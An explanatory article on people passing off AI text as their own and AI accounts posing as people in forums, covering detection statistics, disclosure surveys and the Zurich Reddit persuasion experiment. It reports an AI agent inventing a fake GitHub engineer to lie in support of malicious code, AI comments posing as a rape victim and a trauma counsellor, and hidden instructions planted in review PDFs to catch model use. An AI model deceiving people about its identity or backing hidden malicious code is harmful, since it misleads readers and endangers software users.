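# People Passing Off AI Output as Their Own, and AI Posing as People, in Public Forums

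## What counts as passing off, and who are the parties behind a post?

Passing off a text in a public forum means misrepresenting who or what produced it. A person may post AI output as their own writing, or an AI system may post through an account that looks like a person's. Occasionally, a person poses as an AI system. This happens where strangers read and answer one another, including discussion boards such as Reddit, social networks, review sites, Wikipedia, and GitHub, where programmers share code and comment on it. Readers there depend on attribution, a judgement about who or what produced a text or carried out an act, to decide how far to trust a post and whom to hold responsible for it.

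Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, warned that a proposed change to a piece of open-source software concealed malicious code. In a GitHub comment in July 2026, a user called Lena Brandt, apparently an engineer in Germany, replied that the change was clean and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. Reuters (2026) reported that Brandt did not exist and that an AI agent had created the account. The same agent was posting as miraholt31, the user who had proposed the change. Demir said he had taken the agent for a person "because it was clearly lying to me".

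To readers, the account holder appeared to be Brandt, who did not exist. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up an agent and gives it its instructions, was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that was testing how well AI models can hack. AISI never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The agent ran on Mythos 5, and the model's provider was Anthropic. EU law uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name. GitHub was the platform, and it suspended the fake accounts. These roles are easy to mix up. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, confuses the operator with the provider when it describes the AI as "developed by a British government lab".

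### How a model comes to write as a person

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in a chat, the input is the whole conversation so far, laid out like a theatre script with a tag for each speaker. The procedure is the same whether the next line belongs to a helpful assistant or a German engineer, so inventing a biography requires no special step.

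An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. Software runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it as text and prompts it for the next step. An agent can therefore open an account, post, read the reply and post again while its operator is asleep. An AI account is a forum or social media account whose posts come mainly from an AI system, whether an agent runs it or a person pastes the text in.

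### Actual source and claimed source

Setting the real source of a post against its apparent source gives four combinations.

| | Readers are led to think a person wrote it | Readers are led to think an AI system wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | An ordinary post | Human output shown as AI |
| **An AI system wrote it** | AI output shown as human | An openly automated account |

Passing off occurs only when AI output is presented as human or human output is presented as AI. The second kind is rarer and odder, but it turned up on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, where people directed much of what the agents posted.

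AI output is presented as human in two situations. In the first, a real person claims AI text as their own. Readers are then wrong about how the text was produced but right that a person is behind it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), an early pair of experiments with 30 and 96 participants, found that people did not consider themselves authors of text an AI had generated for them, yet held back from publicly declaring the AI's authorship. In the second situation, an AI account is presented as a person, so the speaker is invented too. Lena Brandt's opinion of the code and her career in Germany, for example, were both made up.

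The table simplifies real cases. Few posts state their source, so the "claim" usually comes from the setting, such as a personal name, a photograph, or a forum rule. "An AI system wrote it" can also describe almost any share of the work.

### From spelling correction to the unattended agent

Posts range continuously from those a person typed unaided to those no person has ever seen, and readers' likely mistake changes across that range.

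Spelling correction is the mildest case. A reader may conclude that the poster spells well, but that rarely affects what the reader does. With polishing, readers start to take clear sentences as a sign that the poster thought clearly, which may not be true. Wikipedia's volunteer editors set a limit on polishing in March 2026. As Reporters' Lab (2026) describes the guideline, editors may accept a model's refinements to their own writing after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.

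A good translation replaces every word of a post but keeps its claims. The reader wrongly infers that the poster is fluent in the language. More seriously, the reader assumes the poster chose the tone and exact wording, so if the translation drops a "perhaps", the poster seems overconfident.

When a person gives an AI notes and posts the draft it writes, readers mistake the AI's reasoning, as well as its wording, for the poster's own. The AI may turn three brief points into five paragraphs, connected by reasons the poster never considered and could not defend if someone replied.

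In other cases, the model writes everything and a person only approves it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes the researchers' statement that they wrote none of the comments and manually reviewed each one to make sure it was not harmful. A reader would have inferred that the commenter believed the argument and had lived the life described in it, but reviewing the comments for harm did not make either true. For example, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison picked out one account, markusruscht, that claimed to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife.

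In the most extreme case, an agent posts unattended, as in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The reader wrongly assumes that a person has read the post and will read any replies.

Researchers have tried to measure this range, but their scores have no natural cut-off. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for locating AI edits word by word, multiplies the scope of the editing (how much of the text it touches) by its intensity (how heavily). If a model lightly edits 80% of one post, at an intensity of 0.25, and rewrites 25% of another, at an intensity of 0.8, both posts score 0.2. But readers have much more reason to care about the AI's role in the second post if the rewritten part contains all the evidence.

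*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) instead uses an edit ratio, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions between the human original and the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. Unedited human writing scores 0, and the researchers assign 1 to fully generated text. A translation would score close to 1, much like a post the model had made up, even though a person supplied all of the translation's ideas. Forum readers could not compute the ratio because they never see the original.

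So the amount of AI text is a poor guide to what the AI contributed. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) therefore recommends that a disclosure (a statement by the poster or operator that AI was used) name the task, such as correcting grammar or producing the first draft. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, use four scales where others use one: whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the model, and how directly its output went into the final text.

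### Four questions that people run together

There are four separate questions to ask about a post: which system produced the words, who the author is, who controls the account, and who is responsible. People tend to answer one and assume they have answered them all. The Wikipedia account TomWikiAssist shows why that assumption fails.

In early March 2026 the account created several articles on subjects such as AI safety and forecasting, and volunteer reviewers recognised the prose as AI-generated. The account then identified itself as an agent built with Claude, Anthropic's model, and OpenClaw, a program for running agents. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor then posted a string of characters designed to halt systems that run on Claude, and the account stopped posting, which fits its description of itself. A few editors still suspected a person playing a prank, but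 overall the evidence about which system produced the text was good.

It did not settle who the author was. The agent posted on its blog, "I wrote those articles" and "I chose them", as quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) would reject that claim. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, they argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything and has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions, and the same argument applies to Claude. But that does not make the agent's operator the author. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, told the agent to edit Wikipedia, and that the agent said it picked the articles and made its changes without human approval. Some sciences accept a senior author who guides a project and vouches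 for the paper without writing any of it, but even that standard requires more checking than Jacobs seems to have done, so on a strict view the articles had no author.

The operator's control was clearer, though not complete. The halting string failed when an editor used it again, and The Wikipedian reports evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code since the string's last use. Jacobs also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, so the blog posts that looked like its spontaneous protest may have been his idea.

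The account's user page included the statement "I take responsibility", which covered the accuracy and sourcing of everything added. In guidelines that appear in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, who edits the philosophy journal *Ethics*, explains why such a statement is empty. Authors must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for their work, and AI tools cannot. Wikipedia's editors also could not simply turn to the operator at the time, because the agent had volunteered the name they had, and it might have been wrong.

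Technical evidence mostly concerns which system produced the words. Some providers now watermark text with a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a text can carry the watermark because somebody used Claude to proofread or translate it.

### When silence deceives

Not everyone who uses AI without saying so does something wrong, and some would say that many of them deceive nobody. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares two cases. In one, you tidy your meeting notes with ChatGPT and a colleague admires how clear they are. In the other, an old friend of your mother's gives a moving eulogy at her funeral, and you later find out that AI wrote it. Sahebi and Montefiore call both deceptive, but treat whether they are wrong as a separate question. An essay in the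 magazine Rationale discusses a case like the first, in which the colleague believes you showed an ability by doing work that you did not do. The essay argues that this is objectionable but arguably permissible, much like undisclosed spell-checking, and that what counts as trivial depends on context. Mourners take a eulogy as evidence of what the speaker feels, so using AI to write one is far from trivial.

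A more permissive view starts from ghostwriting. Anderson, in *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, asks whether a grudging acceptance of ghostwriters has prepared the way for everyone to hand off the work of writing, and the version of the essay in Fortune (2026) traces the quarrel back more than a century. Readers of a politician's memoir may expect only that the politician stands behind it, and readers of a forum post may expect no more of the person who posted it. If so, silence about the help misleads nobody. Anwar (2026), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, takes nearly the opposite position on scholarly publishing, arguing that the real crisis of authorship there is undeclared AI use. Whether undeclared help misleads readers depends largely on what the setting has led them to expect.

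People sometimes also object to AI use that has been disclosed. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at another university, and a line in tiny type credited ChatGPT. Students were furious and the university apologised.

The ghostwriting defence fails wherever a forum has promised human authors. The rules of r/changemyview bar undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said in an announcement, preserved by the AI Incident Database, that they would have turned the Zurich researchers down. The defence also requires a real client who adopts the text and can answer questions about it. There was no such person behind Lena Brandt, whose agreement with miraholt31 looked like a second opinion although both came from one agent.

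In less clear-cut cases, readers and writers have different expectations about disclosure. Fang and colleagues gave 727 US adults a short hypothetical scenario, from either the reader's or the writer's side, in which no rule forbade AI. Where the AI had taken the lead, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. Where the writer had steered the model towards a definite goal, the fitted coefficients implied almost equal odds for the two groups. Whether the text was meant to teach, to entertain or to let readers evaluate the writer made no detectable difference. People may act differently in real cases, but these judgements suggest that a poster who lets a model take the lead can sincerely believe there is nothing to disclose, while a reader of the same post would feel misled.

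## How often do people present AI output as their own, and why do they hide it?

The share of AI writing in public text varies greatly by setting. About nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of it at the end of 2025, compared with about one in fifty Reddit replies sampled in mid-2026. Neither number measures passing off, because both include AI-assisted texts whether or not the writer disclosed the help. The evidence on hiding comes from surveys and from a few places that banned AI outright, where anyone who used it had a reason to hide it.

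### Estimating a share without judging single texts

Judging a single text is error-prone, but a researcher who only wants the AI share of a large collection can avoid doing it. Language models use some words more often than people do. If a fraction a of the texts in a collection come from AI, the share of all texts that contain such a marker word is

observed rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

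Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human texts, 5% of AI texts and 2% of a collection containing both. If a is the share of the collection written by AI, then 2 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 5, which simplifies to 2 = 1 + 4a, so a is 25%. The word would still be a poor test of any one text. If the collection had 10,000 texts, 200 would contain the word, and people would have written 75 of those.

A word's frequency in real documents is easy to count, but its frequencies in human and AI text are harder to get. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models generate text, measured its word frequencies, and looked for the AI share that best explained the frequencies in real documents. They tested the method on mixtures of AI text and pre-ChatGPT documents in known proportions. For press releases, the estimates were between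 2 and 3.3 percentage points too high.

A bigger worry is that the estimated AI rate depends on which model a researcher prompts, and how. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) that two groups using this method on the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35% and 18%.

Their own method uses no generated text and starts instead from 379 style words whose use in biomedical abstracts jumped in 2024, as listed in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024). For each word, the researchers fit a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extend it to predict what share of abstracts would contain the word today if nobody used AI. They predicted that "these" would appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared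 in 50%. Nobody knows what share of abstracts written with AI contain "these", but it cannot exceed 100%. Putting 100% into the formula gives the lowest possible estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI: (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%.

That is only a lower bound, since many AI-edited abstracts do not contain "these". To raise it, Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain at least one word from a set. The set must be large enough that almost every AI-edited paper contains one of its words, which makes the assumed rate of 100% for those papers nearly true, but if it is too large, almost every human-written paper contains one too and there is no rise left to measure. They discard sets with too much statistical error and use the one that gives the highest lower bound. In simulations where the share of AI-edited papers was known, the result was always within two percentage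 points of it.

All these methods fail if the human rate changes for other reasons. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary. In the worked example, if 1.5% of human texts now contained the marker word, the true AI share would be 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%, but a researcher still using the old 1% would report 25%. Other writers avoid words that have become known as AI words, which makes the estimate too low. Models also change. If newer ones used the word in only 3% of their texts and the human rate were still 1%, the true share would be 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues think that human vocabulary changes more slowly than AI editing spreads, which is plausible for 2023 but less certain with each year since.

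The same formula can correct the output of AI-text detectors, which estimate from style whether a text is AI-written. The detector's false positive rate (the share of human texts it wrongly flags) replaces the human rate, and the share of AI texts it catches replaces the AI rate. Such corrections can change an estimate a great deal. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and reported the raw share flagged, which was 10% overall and over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew on the same web archive a month later, used Open Pangram with a second detector for English, and corrected for both kinds of error. They estimated that about 24% of pages had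 AI-generated or AI-edited text. Most of the gap between 10% and 24% must come from the correction, the weighting of pages and the rules for which pages count. The second sample covered all languages, but this cannot explain the gap, because Visokay, Pan and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

### Forums and social networks

The most recent figures for social networks come from Pangram, the company behind that detector. Between April and June 2026 it collected 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from people who had installed its browser extension and agreed to share their data, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The shares that it classified as fully AI-generated appear in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*:

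| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Replies on Reddit were 98% human-written. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* makes clear that these figures cover what users of Pangram's extension scrolled past, and people who install an AI detector may have unusual feeds. Pangram also sells detection, so it gains from alarming numbers. Still, neither problem would obviously produce a tenfold difference between short posts on LinkedIn and on Reddit.

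Older Reddit data also point to low overall use. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 large Reddit communities and kept the 9 million that were long enough to score. They counted a comment as AI text only if their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave it a probability of at least 99%. AI text was marginal overall, though its monthly share peaked at 8.5% on r/teenagers and 6.3% on r/askscience. On r/politics it never passed 1.3%, which La Cava and colleagues suggest is because people who come to argue want to express their own views.

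Such a strict threshold misses a lot of AI text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), which applied the detector to 223,775 comments from 149 communities, also found that GPT-4o was the only model it could reliably recognise in comments. The study found no extra rise in machine-like comments in communities where people ask for information, compared with other communities, and a second detector gave the same result. But this comparison would miss a rise that happened everywhere at once. Reddit comments probably do contain less AI text than LinkedIn posts, though how much less is uncertain.

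### Reviews and press releases

The available count for product reviews also comes from Pangram. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products through the company's detector, which flagged 909. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. Amazon had marked 93% of the flagged reviews "Verified Purchase". Spero concludes that the badge no longer deserves trust, but many of these reviewers may have bought the product and then asked a chatbot to write up their opinion.

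Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, look for AI's effects on reviews rather than estimating how many it writes, which they say they cannot do. Using 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024, they compared the days just before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. If people use AI to fake reviews, the change should appear mainly in unverified reviews, which Trustpilot has not linked to a real transaction. In the week after such events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect came from new models, not price cuts. Lerman and colleagues suspect that businesses are attacking their competitors, but add that Trustpilot may just be better at removing fake praise. The study shows that reviews changed when better models arrived, but it cannot identify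 who wrote any of them.

Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences in 537,413 corporate press releases that a model had written or substantially changed. On the distribution service Newswire, the share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, it levelled off at about 16%. The share in United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024, and in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau it was 17.7% in August 2024.

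Most of these curves flatten from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that the people inclined to use AI had all started, or that newer models' text had become harder to recognise. Later work makes the second more likely, at least as a partial explanation. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text on the web spread by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, compared with 4.6 before.

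Newspaper articles usually carry bylines, so undisclosed AI text misleads readers about what a named person wrote. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covered 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. The researchers checked their detector, Pangram, against another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on nearly all the articles Pangram had labeled human, but of the 500 Pangram had labeled AI-written, GPTZero labeled 108 human. The 9% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

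### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers. By December 2025, 89% showed signs of AI writing or editing, with a standard error of three points. This counts every paper in which a model wrote or edited any part, so it is not the share of text written by AI. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, showed such signs, compared with 32% of those from methods sections.

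Much of this may be help with English. The 2025 estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley offers a rough check on the total. Over 70% of the researchers surveyed said they used AI for writing assistance.

Concealment is easier to see in peer review, because some conferences forbid reviewers to use AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using AI at all and let others use language models to understand papers and polish their own text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of how many reviewers broke the ban, and the highest is thirty times the lowest.

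The lowest estimate comes from instructions that the organisers hid in each PDF, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both. This method caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in its words without noticing the phrases. In a later anonymous survey that excluded the people who had been caught, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted to using a language model. The detector Pangram classified 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. That probably overstates the violations, because the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, and detectors often flag human text that software has polished. The true share plausibly lies between the survey's figure and the detector's.

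The ban did change behaviour. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful AI use mostly blamed their workload, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, were almost fully AI-generated. That figure doesn't include milder use. A detector that labels reviews only as human or AI probably misses many in which a person made the judgements and a model polished the prose, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026).

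### What employees admit

The best-known survey of concealment is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 57% of employees hide their use of AI and present its output as their own.

HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* opens with employees who present AI content as their own, but its 57% figure is for people who "were not transparent" about using AI or avoided revealing it. Someone who never tells a manager that a chatbot tidied an email fits the second description but hardly fits the first. The figure is better evidence that people don't disclose their AI use than that they falsely claim authorship.

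According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 58% of the employees surveyed intentionally use AI at work. If only they were asked about hiding it, the 57% who said they do would be about a third of all employees surveyed. These figures also come from workplaces, where the audience is a boss or a client. No comparable survey covers what people hide from strangers on a forum, where the writer risks less and is unlikely to be asked about AI use.

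### What disclosure costs

Schilke and Reimann, two business professors at the University of Arizona, tested how admitting to AI use affects trust. Their article *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. The basic method was to show people the same work with and without a statement that AI had helped produce it. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* quotes Schilke as saying that trust fell significantly in every experiment. Datbot's *AI transparency with customers*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the fall at 18% for investors judging an advertiser and 20% for clients judging a graphic designer. Those percentages are second-hand and depend on where the rating scale starts, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

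Trust fell whether people disclosed their AI use by choice or because a rule required it. It fell less among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. In the last five experiments, Schilke and Reimann also tested what happened when a third party revealed the AI use, and found that this reduced trust more than when people disclosed it themselves.

Experiments on product reviews help explain the penalty. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) showed participants reviews written by people and by ChatGPT, and varied the stated source regardless of the real one. Participants rated a review as less useful and less persuasive when they believed AI had written it, but the real source made no difference to their ratings. A second experiment added reviews that a person had written and AI had edited, and the penalty for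 those was smaller. When the researchers described a review as based on a "verified in-person experience", the penalty largely disappeared.

So these readers seem to have objected mainly to the possibility that nobody had used the product. That only partly supports Schilke and Reimann, because these readers were judging the quality of a text and Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person. But it suggests that disclosing AI use could do less damage if people also said what they contributed. Instead of just "written with AI", a reviewer could address the reader's main worry by writing "I stayed at this hotel for three nights and used ChatGPT to write this up".

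Using AI can benefit an author as long as nobody minds or notices. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 1, and compared each post with others by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in a post's score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. Length, links, direct requests for a response and a few other features statistically accounted for 92% of this association. The AI posts tended to be longer and had fewer links, and links are associated with lower engagement on LinkedIn. An author could therefore probably get most of the benefit by writing longer posts unaided, but writing long posts takes less effort with a model.

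Knight and colleagues found the opposite on Yelp and Amazon in 2023, where reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written received fewer "useful" and "helpful" votes. Those models were older, and someone looking for a restaurant has more reason to care whether the reviewer ate there than someone scrolling through career advice has to care whether a person wrote it.

Together, these results give a writer who cares only about reputation a reason not to disclose AI use. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three, and the actual chance is usually far lower. At ICML, more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers admitted to breaking a ban on AI use, but the trap flagged only 1.5% of the reviews under that ban. The calculation could change if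 disclosure became routine, but in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say they do not know whether the penalty will fade.

Organizations that hide their use of AI can lose money as well as trust when it is discovered. In 2025, the Australian branch of the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare system to a government department for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the team had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The invented references did much of the damage, so the case does not show how much harm came from hiding the AI use itself. As often happens, the disclosure came only after a reader had found evidence.

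### Credit lines in code

In open-source software, a programmer can take credit for an agent's work without writing anything false. Git, the program that keeps a project's history, labels each set of changes, called a commit, with the name and email address in the user's settings, and does not check them. If an agent runs on a programmer's computer, its commits carry only the programmer's name unless the tool adds its own. By convention, a line in the commit message that begins "Co-authored-by" credits any other contributor.

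Some coding tools add a credit by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line naming Claude, which users can turn off. GitHub's Copilot coding agent lists itself as the commit's author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Code copied from a chat window comes with no credit.

If an AI tool leaves it to users to add a line crediting it, they may omit the line merely out of habit. Removing a line that the tool added is a choice, but not always a deceptive one, because some programmers regard the line as advertising or think that whoever submits code should answer for it alone. Project maintainers also differ in whether they want AI use declared.

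Counting credit lines therefore gives only a minimum for agent use. If 4% of a project's commits carry a credit line, and half of the people who use agents leave it in, agents contributed to 8% of the commits. If only one in ten leaves it in, the figure is 40%. Researchers cannot tell from the count alone whether a project has few agents or most of its contributors have switched the credit off.

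## How well do AI accounts pass as people?

How well an AI account passes as a person is separate from how well it persuades, since it may do either without the other. The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview is relevant to both because its accounts argued with strangers who had no warning that they might be talking to an AI. Laboratory tests have since measured how often people mistake a model for a person when they are trying to tell the difference.

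### How the Zurich accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft, uses "deltas" to measure persuasion on r/changemyview. An original poster awards a delta to the writer of a reply that shifts their view.

Software removed posts that called for knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style.

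For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. A model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers' check for harmful comments let through many invented personal histories. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, according to *META*, a post by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in a public archive of the experiment. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% mentioned formal credentials. Readers have no practical way to check a stranger's account of an assault, though they can ask for the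 source of a statistic.

### How persuasive were they?

The draft compares the AI replies with other users' direct replies to posts:

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on the community's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Other users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did three to six times as well as everyone else's. Profiling had no clear benefit, since the generic and personalised replies did almost equally well. Imitating the community's style did not help either, and may have hurt.

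The AI's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted and analysed only 478. Posters who leave their posts up may also be the ones who stay to argue and award deltas, and the researchers do not explain whether they filtered the comparison group in the same way. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI replies earned about 70 deltas. In a rough worst case, where the deleted posts would have added none, the rate is 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the rate for other users. The final totals in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a similar rate of 7.7%.

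The comparison also favoured the AI, because each of its replies was the best of 16 candidates, while the human comments included ones written quickly on phones. The researchers partly address this by ranking the AI against individual users. Its personalised replies did better than 98% of "experts", defined as users who had posted at least 30 comments in the preceding year and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

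Some of the "other users" may have been bots. *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (The Atlantic, 2025) points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to sharpen their arguments. If that assumption is wrong, people would look more persuasive than they are. For example, if AI had written 5% of the comparison comments and these had earned deltas 17% of the time, the human rate would be 1.9% instead of 2.7%. It would be a worse problem if bots were awarding deltas, because the experiment would then have measured AI persuading AI. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) raises this possibility, and nobody can say which way it would move the results.

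A delta can mean that the poster has conceded only one point, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. People who post on r/changemyview have asked to be argued with, so the rates are weak evidence of how other readers would respond.

### Did anyone notice?

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The forum's rules discourage such accusations, which weakens this as evidence that the accounts passed as people. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts.

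Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, according to the researchers' statement reported in Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Shadow-banned accounts could still see the forum, but other users could not see their comments. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Reddit may have reacted to behavior such as when and how often the accounts posted, and not to their prose. But the claim that users suspected nothing is effectively based on the other 13 accounts.

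The comments were also unusual as a group. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% contained some disagreement or correction and 75% cited an outside source, both well above the levels earlier studies found in human comments on the forum. Those studies used different threads, so the comparison is loose. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), which simulated Reddit discussions about the 2016 US election, found a similar pattern. Its AI comments were hard to tell from real ones by reading, but the two kinds were clearly separate once software had converted them into numbers representing their meaning.

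### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The moderators objected to the deception and the profiling. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands.

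The researchers replied that an experiment with consent could not show how people behave when they do not suspect persuasion, the situation a malicious operator would exploit. They added that their accounts had posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids the harm, but it can't show whether an account would survive on a live forum, so the researchers had a point about what a live experiment could teach them. That does not explain why they hid the experiment from the moderators, since only the users had to be unaware and the moderators could have decided on their behalf.

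Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Once the story was public, it promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. As a result, outside researchers cannot properly check the delta rates, although they can read the archived comments.

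### Turing tests with recent models

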